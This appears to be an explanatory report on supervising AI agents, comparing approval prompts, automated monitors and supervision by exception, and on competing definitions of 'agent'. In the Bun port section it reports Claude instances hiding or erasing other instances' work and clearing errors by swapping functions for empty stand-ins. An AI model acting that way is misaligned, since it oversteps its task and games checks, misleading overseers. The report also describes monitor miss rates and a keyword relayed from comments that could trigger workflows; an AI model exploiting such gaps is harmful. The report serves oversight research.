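| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
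| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the check and the tester would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the check alone. A person who clicks through every prompt adds almost nothing to a decent monitor. If a reviewer has a 13.6% chance of catching an error, the firm's review rule makes a €4 review worth its cost only for payments above about €1,471, up from €286.

The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At the invoice firm, reviewing every invoice means about 50 approvals per working day, instead of five when only flagged invoices are reviewed. If the employee's attention fell in the same proportion, from 70% to about 21%, reviewing all 1,000 invoices would stop about four wrong payments a month, fewer than half as many as reviewing only the 100 flagged ones.

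But fatigue explains only a small part of the failure. Even the fresh testers approved five out of six dangerous commands, so showing people fewer prompts of the same kind wouldn't have helped much.

The 13.6% figure may be too pessimistic for other settings. The testers had no project of their own to lose, and the company that ran the comparison sells the winning product. The experiment also counted only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In a separate test, though, Anthropic's check stopped very few harmless actions. Willison accepts that asking people to confirm actions every few steps doesn't produce safe behaviour, but he points to the 11% that the check missed and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

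Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the percentages apply only to flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, its rate would look lower even if it were no safer.

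Research on automation bias helps explain when reviewers fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they held a more favourable view of AI. Most approval prompts also make refusing take more effort than approving, because approving takes one click and refusing means working out what to do instead.

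Automation bias isn't universal, however. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of it in nine studies and none in four others, all of which used experts on tasks from their own field. Several of the nine paid online workers to make judgments in which they had no stake or expertise, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The studies among the nine that used experts on realistic tasks found much less bias. An accounts clerk who has dealt with a supplier for ten years may therefore catch far more than Anthropic's testers did, at least on the invoices the clerk has time to read.

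*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) provides more encouraging evidence about supervision. Participants watched an agent operate websites with *dark patterns*, designs that push users into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. In 14 of the 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the dark pattern while supervising the agent, partly because they were cautious and often ended the task when the agent did something unexpected. But they concentrated on the agent's chosen path and noticed less of the rest of the page. Eight said they often missed an action while switching between the agent's written plan and its actions on screen.

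### Knowing when to step in

Evidence against approving everything doesn't by itself show that supervising by exception works, because a supervisor still has to notice that something is wrong, understand what the agent needs and have a way to intervene. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025; presented at a conference in May 2026), Shome, Krishnan and Das watched 31 people try to supervise two commercial agents, OpenAI's Operator and Manus. The participants often used chatbots but had never used an agent. They had 20 minutes per task to plan a holiday, make slides or decide how to spend $2,000 on personal development.

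Some participants misunderstood what the agent was asking them to do. While making slides, Operator repeatedly asked users to take over the browser and sign in to Google Slides, after which they were supposed to hand control back. One participant thought they were supposed to make the slides themselves, and complained that Operator was "throwing the job back at me". The handover worked in that the agent stopped and a person was available, but the person misunderstood what they had to do.

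Others didn't realise they were needed. Fourteen of the 31 had at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a suspected bot. Operator generally froze without an error message, and many users didn't notice the failure or blamed their own computer. Participants also wanted better ways to intervene, including a pause button for when the agent was "going off the rails".

Despite this, users liked the agents, so satisfaction evidently doesn't show that a user could stop a mistake. On a standard usability scale from 0 to 100, Operator averaged 88.8 for holiday planning, and Manus averaged 90.6 for slides.

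Shome and colleagues used interviews and observation rather than measurement, and they didn't compare the agents with a chatbot or with doing the task by hand. The sample was small, the users were beginners, and both products have changed since. Trained staff would probably learn what a takeover request means within a week, but they might still struggle when an agent fails without any visible sign.

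The trigger that calls the supervisor also varies in quality, even between systems that are equally good at the task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. A firm that compared only their accuracy would not see that one requires about a third more reviews.

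The evidence therefore counts against asking people to approve a long series of small actions, particularly when they see only a raw command. It supports asking for fewer approvals, giving people better information for each one, and checking everything else automatically. It gives much less support to the idea that a person who only watches will step in at the right time. For the invoice firm, this favours version D with good triggers over version C, provided that someone also checks a sample of the 900 payments that no trigger flags.

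### What an approval rate cannot show

The 97% approval rate for Claude Code's prompts looks damning, and Anthropic takes it as a sign that many users click through by reflex. But good proposals produce a high rate too. In the terms of the review rule, where p is the error rate, d the share of errors caught and f the share of correct payments refused, the approval rate is

1 − p × d − (1 − p) × f.

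Very different situations can give the same result. Each of these reviewers approves 970 of 1,000 payments:

| | Wrong payments proposed | Wrong payments refused | Correct payments refused | Wrong payments approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer, good agent | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Inattentive reviewer, poor agent | 200 | 30 | 0 | 170 |
| Reviewer who refuses 3% at random | 30 | about 1 | about 29 | about 29 |

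A manager who sees only the approval rate can't tell these people apart, and neither can a court deciding whether their involvement was meaningful.

The rate can be misleading, as Claude Code's own figures show. Users refused 3% of prompts. If all of those were dangerous, and users caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, as in the experiment, then about 22% of all prompts would have been dangerous, which is hard to believe. Either most refusals have other causes, such as a user wanting the job done differently, or people pay more attention in their own projects than the paid testers did, or both.

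Planted errors distinguish between the possibilities because the tester knows the right answer. The firm could slip 50 false invoices a year into the employee's queue and make sure the software never pays them. If the employee refuses 35, the estimate of d is 70%, with a plausible range of about 56% to 81%. The firm can then use that estimate to work out roughly how many real errors got through. If the employee correctly refuses 30 of 1,000 real payments, about 43 were probably wrong, and 13 of those went out.

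The estimate depends on how realistic the false invoices are and how often they appear. Crude fakes overstate the employee's attentiveness, and frequent ones may make the employee more attentive than usual, though the firm might not mind that. The firm should also count how many correct payments the employee refuses, because someone who refused every payment would catch every false invoice.

Some recent experiments include both measurements. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) gave each participant a sequence of 18 actions by an agent, of which 11 were necessary for the task and seven went beyond it. A participant who approved only the necessary actions would have an approval rate of 61%, compared with 100% for one who approved everything. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they were happy with each action that had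 gone ahead, which is useful because people differ on what counts as going too far.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tests both the people making decisions and the information they are given. Its 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions on a mix of unsafe and legitimate requests, using one of four interfaces. Two of the interfaces gave the same facts, but one listed earlier actions chronologically and the other organised them around their combined consequences. Any difference between those two groups would come from the presentation, apart from chance differences between groups of only 20 people. The invoice firm could run a similar comparison by showing some employees the supplier's original email next to the payment request and others only the agent's summary.

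Supervision by exception needs a different test because most cases never reach the supervisor. The firm would have to plant errors among the payments that no trigger flags and record whether anyone noticed and how long it took. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring detection, time, the quality of the intervention and the outcome of the recovery. If the bank can recall a transfer only within 30 minutes and the supervisor usually takes two hours to find the error, the supervisor can spot mistakes but has no control over the payment.

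## Where the definitions disagree about the same system

The invoice firm's five versions all do the same job, so any difference between their labels comes from the definitions. The table applies four of these definitions. Its last column uses the glossary from the FSB's June 2026 draft.

| Version | Invoices a person sees each month | Anthropic's distinction | Taxonomy of Sapkota and colleagues | User's role, from Feng and colleagues | Definition by the FSB |
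|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | Workflow | Probably neither | Approver | Probably not agentic AI |
| B | 50 | Workflow | Probably neither | Approver | Doubtful |
| C | 1,000 | Agent | AI agent | Approver | Doubtful |
| D | 50 | Agent | AI agent | Approver | Agentic AI |
| E | 50 | Several agents, or a workflow | Agentic AI | Approver, though the coordinating model is a user too | Agentic AI |

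Every version fits at least one of the four definitions, because Feng and colleagues' broad definition of an agent includes even version A, which most engineers would call a script with a language model in it.

### Why B can leave less to people than C

Only version C is an agent in Anthropic's sense, yet its employee sees 1,000 invoices a month, while version B's employee sees 50. If the firm banned agents from its payment system because it feared unattended payments, it would have to reject C, which never pays without approval. It could still buy B, which sends 950 payments a month that nobody looks at.

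The comparison changes if it covers every step, not only payments. If each invoice takes six steps, 5,000 of version C's 6,000 steps a month go ahead without anyone's agreement. In version B, people can review the order of the steps before launch. They are less involved in B during the month, but they can settle more beforehand. A buyer can learn from Anthropic's label what people can review in advance, but not how many payments they will see.

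### The other disagreements in the table

The FSB's definition is hardest to apply to versions B and C, because each meets a different part of it. B acts with limited oversight, but comparing an invoice with an order is hardly a "complex and extended" task. C may do complex work, but an employee approves every payment. Neither version would meet the definition unless it were read generously. The draft's description of agents as systems that plan and reason would exclude B, since program code does B's planning.

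The FSB seems to have been aware of the difficulty. It asked respondents whether the glossary's definitions were clear, and explained that it had compiled many of the terms from general usage in the field, which is a poor guide when people use a term in conflicting ways.

Version D is agentic AI under the FSB's definition but not under that of Sapkota and colleagues, who call any single agent an "AI agent", however freely it acts. Bank staff who learned the term from Sapkota and colleagues' taxonomy could conclude that the FSB's advice on agentic AI applies only to version E. Version C causes a smaller problem, because it has the structure of an AI agent but the taxonomy describes such agents as needing little or no human intervention once deployed. The 1,000 approvals disqualify C only if that description is a requirement.

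Version E is a workflow under the definition in Anthropic's 2024 post, but a multi-agent system under the one in Anthropic's later guide. The user roles don't distinguish between the five versions.

### A model that writes its own workflow

Anthropic's 2024 distinction assumes that somebody has defined a workflow's path before the work starts, but a newer feature of its coding tool makes that assumption doubtful. According to *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*, Claude writes a script for the user's task, and the script then runs tens to hundreds of "subagents", which are further instances of Claude with their own tools.

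The feature's documentation, Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, compares it with three other ways of organising such work, including by "Who decides what runs next". A model decides turn by turn with ordinary subagents and teams of agents, while the script decides in a dynamic workflow. In one sample script, a subagent lists every file in a folder, and the script then starts another subagent for each file to check it for missing login controls. According to Anthropic, scripts can't read the clock or generate random numbers, so a repeated run makes the same calls.

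At the top level, code directs the system while it runs. But a model wrote that code, perhaps a minute earlier, and each subagent still chooses its own steps within its part of the task. A model that writes its plan as code is arguably directing its own process, which was Anthropic's test for an agent. If the user saves the script and runs it again later, the path is predefined on any reading, so the same unchanged file could start as an agent's plan and become a workflow.

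For the user, it matters more whether anyone reads the script before it runs. In Claude Code, this depends on a setting. In manual mode, the user sees the planned phases before each run and can open the script. In auto mode, the software prompts the user only at the first launch, or never if the user has bypassed permission checks. Another setting, "ultracode", lets Claude decide which tasks to run as workflows, and combined with auto mode it removes that first prompt too.

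The software also has to check that a person asked for the workflow. In earlier versions, a keyword could start one even if it was in a comment that other software had relayed into the session. Anthropic has since limited the keyword to prompts the user types.

### Jarred Sumner's port of Bun

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes what is probably the largest documented use of dynamic workflows. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript. In May 2026, he used Claude to translate its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust. He ran about 50 dynamic workflows over 11 days, with up to 64 instances of Claude working at once. In a typical loop, one instance wrote the code, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the reasoning of the instance that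 wrote them, much as the monitor in Claude Code's auto mode doesn't see an agent's explanations.

Sumner couldn't have approved each change. The instances made 6,502 commits (saved sets of changes), not counting merges, with a peak of 695 in an hour, or about one every five seconds. Reading each commit for one minute would have taken him 108 hours.

He supervised the process instead. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, then read the resulting guide and tried the loop on three files before starting on all 1,448. Two minutes into the full run, some Claude instances began using commands that could hide or erase the others' unfinished work, so he had Claude edit the workflow to forbid those commands. Later, instances got rid of errors by replacing functions with empty stand-ins, so he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long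 comment to justify it. At the end he checked that the tests were running, tried the program himself and merged the new code into the main version.

Willison (2026) calls this "agentic engineering", while Sumner calls the loops workflows, and both descriptions are fair. Sapkota and colleagues' taxonomy would probably classify it as agentic AI because the instances had specialised roles, although a script coordinated them. On Feng and colleagues' scale, Sumner was closest to a consultant when he requested changes to the loops, an approver when he merged the result, and at most an observer of individual commits, so a single level would describe the project badly.

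Sumner's account is detailed, but he has a stake in the result. He works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a version of its model that wasn't yet public. He reports 19 known regressions (things that worked before the port and broke afterwards), all since fixed. Most involved code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently, and a person reading line by line might have missed those too.

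The arrangement also depended on Bun's existing tests, which make over a million checks and work regardless of the language Bun is written in. Sumner could use them to judge the result without reading a million new lines. The invoice firm has nothing similar, since no test suite can determine whether a supplier's freight charge was due.

### Products sold as agents that follow a script

Some products have the opposite problem: their sellers call them agents, but they are only scripts or ordinary chatbots. In June 2025, the research firm Gartner (2025) predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027. In the same announcement, reprinted in MSP Channel's *Gartner predicts over 40% of Agentic AI projects will Be cancelled*, it accused many vendors of "agent washing", or rebranding assistants, chatbots and robotic process automation (software that repeats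 fixed steps on a screen) that lack substantial agentic capabilities. Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of agentic AI vendors were real.

Gartner's estimate has little visible support. Gartner didn't list the 130 vendors or explain how it counted them. The announcement reports a poll of 3,412 webinar attendees, but the poll was about how much their organisations had invested in agentic AI, not about vendors' products. "Thousands" is also vague, since 130 would be 6.5% of 2,000 vendors but only 1.3% of 10,000. The estimate predates most of the agents now on sale, so it can't show how common the practice is today.

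Whether a product counts as agent washing depends on the definition. If a supplier sells version B as an "invoice agent", the label is misleading under Anthropic's definition and correct under Feng and colleagues'. To find out how the software works, a buyer can ask what determines the next step, or submit an invoice with an unexpected charge and check whether the software looks for an explanation. A fixed script will follow one of its existing branches, but an agent may respond the same way if that is sensible, so one test isn't conclusive.

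The buyer may not need an agent. Gartner analyst Anushree Verma said that many uses sold as agentic didn't need to be, according to The Nation Thailand's *Over 40% of agentic AI projects will be cancelled*. For invoices that nearly always match their orders, version B may be the better product, whatever it is called.

Selling an agent as a script is more dangerous than selling a script as an agent, which wastes the buyer's money. A supplier that sells version D as "workflow automation" might avoid the security review that a cautious firm requires for agents. The buyer may then give the agent access to payments without deciding what a person should approve.

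### How the AI Agent Index decides what to include

Researchers who catalogue agents need a definition to decide which systems to include. The first catalogue, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), covered systems that can plan and carry out complex tasks with limited human involvement. It included 67 of them, according to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*. The next edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), has only 30 because its compilers substantially revised the criteria and chose to cover fewer systems in more depth. The number of agents didn't fall by half, and percentages from the two editions aren't comparable.

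To qualify for the new edition, a system has to meet all four of its agency criteria, which the project sets out in its updated *Further Details*:

- **autonomy:** it works with minimal human oversight;
- **goal complexity:** it plans over a long period, sets subgoals and makes at least three tool calls by itself;
- **environmental interaction:** it can change things outside itself and choose its tools;
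- **generality:** it can handle a range of related tasks.

The system must also be publicly available and pass a test of importance, such as more than 10,000 searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion.

Version B doesn't meet the criteria, even leaving aside availability and importance, because its model doesn't choose tools. Version C makes enough tool calls, but its 1,000 approvals are hard to reconcile with minimal oversight. Even version D, which all four definitions in the table treat as either an agent or agentic AI, might fail on generality because it only handles invoices. The criteria suit a catalogue of prominent general products but are a poor way for a firm to decide whether its own software needs supervision.

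The AI Agent Index places chat agents at autonomy levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 to 5. Agents for businesses are at level 1 or 2 while someone is designing them and at levels 3 to 5 once deployed. The employee who sets up a business agent may direct it closely, but the customers and colleagues it later affects may have no such control. A buyer who watches a demonstration of the design stage could easily underestimate how much the product will do on its own.

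These levels are based on public information and correspondence with developers. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, the researchers found no public information for 198 of the Index's 1,350 fields, or about 15%. The gaps were mostly in the categories on safety and on how agents interact with other systems. Thirteen agents had what the researchers call "frontier levels" of autonomy, but developers disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent itself for only four of them.

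### One definition, many definitions or none

People who want to reduce the confusion can agree on a standard definition, define the terms in each document, or replace the label with a description.

Lassiter and Bent make the best argument for shared criteria. Researchers may test systems with very different capabilities and call all of them agents, so their results are hard to compare or reproduce. Shared criteria would also let anyone check claims like Gartner's by applying the same test to the same vendors.

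The main drawback of a standard is that whoever writes it has to choose which difference matters. Versions A to D are the four combinations of whether a model chooses the steps and whether a person approves every payment. A single yes-or-no label must therefore group at least two of them together. If the standard depends on who chooses the steps, it groups C with D and doesn't show that nobody sees 950 of D's payments. A standard may also become outdated quickly. Seventeen months after Anthropic's post, Sumner was using workflows that a model had written.

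Each document can define its terms to suit its own purpose. Feng and colleagues define "agent", "user" and "autonomy" at the start of their paper because the words can mean different things elsewhere. The AI Agent Index sets a minimum number of tool calls to keep its catalogue manageable, whereas a data protection authority cares whether a person took part in a decision and can ignore the number of tool calls.

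But readers then have to translate between documents, and ten definitions produce 45 pairs to compare (10 × 9 / 2). Writers also repeat claims without the definitions behind them. Cyprus Mail's *Over 40 per cent of agentic AI projects will be scrapped* (2025) reports Gartner's figure of 130 real vendors and explains AI agents as systems that can "autonomously complete goals and take action". Version B arguably does both when it pays an invoice, so a reader who has only that explanation could count its supplier among the 130.

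A description avoids the label by giving three facts about a system:

| System | Who chooses the steps | What it may do without asking | When a person must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version B | Program code | Pay when the records match and the sum is within the limit | For about 50 exceptions a month |
| Version C | The model | Search records and write to suppliers | Before every payment |
| Port of Bun | Scripts that Claude wrote, and the subagents within each task | Change a separate copy of the code | Before the new code replaces the old |

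The best argument for this is that it separates B from C and still works for designs nobody had in mind when writing the definitions. An auditor can also check each fact against the code, the permissions or the record of past runs. Anthropic's documentation already states one of the three facts, which is who decides what runs next.

The main drawback of a description is the effort it takes. Someone has to update it whenever the system gets a new tool, and suppliers have to disclose the facts it relies on, which many don't do now. A description is also too long for a headline.

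Legislators can attach a duty to one of the facts instead of to a category, as the GDPR's rule on automated decisions already does with human involvement. For the invoice firm, which has to decide what its employee approves, a description is the most useful of the three. Researchers who count agents or compare their test results still need a definition, and they would gain most from sharing one.

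### A study of whether people classify systems alike

A standard definition would help only if people applied it consistently. There seems to be no published study that tests this by having independent raters apply the same definition to the same systems. The AI Agent Index may provide some initial evidence. AI Agent Knowledge Base's *Agent Index*, an unofficial wiki page, reports that seven expert annotators worked on the 2025 edition. If two or more of them graded the same agents separately, their grades would show how often experts agree on a level of autonomy.

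A proper study could use 100 systems, including clear cases, routers, dynamic workflows and rebranded chatbots. For each one, the researchers would prepare a file with the code's structure, the list of tools, the permissions and the records of several runs, and remove the seller's labels. The file needs records of runs because, as Feng and colleagues point out, inspecting code takes few resources but doesn't capture how a system interacts with its user. Engineers, buyers and lawyers would then classify the systems, each working alone. Each would receive, at random, either one of the four definitions in the first table or only the three-part description.

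The percentage of systems on which two raters agree would be misleading by itself, because raters who call nearly everything an agent agree often by chance. Researchers usually correct for this with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two raters agree on 80 of the 100 systems, and each calls 70 of them agents. Chance alone would produce agreement on 58% (0.7² + 0.3²), so κ is 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52. If they agree on 80 but each calls 90 of the systems agents, chance agreement is 82% and κ is about −0.11, slightly worse than guessing. For the five user roles, the researchers could use a weighted version that treats a disagreement between levels 4 and 5 as less serious than one between levels 1 and 5.

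The study should also ask each rater to estimate how many of 1,000 cases a person would see before the system acted, and compare the estimates with the system's records. Every rater might correctly call version B a workflow and still assume that an employee checks each payment. The definition would then be reliable but wouldn't help anyone decide how to supervise the system. If the raters with only the description estimated much more accurately than the others, that would be strong evidence for using descriptions in contracts and oversight policies. If they did no better, the extra work of writing descriptions would be hard to justify.
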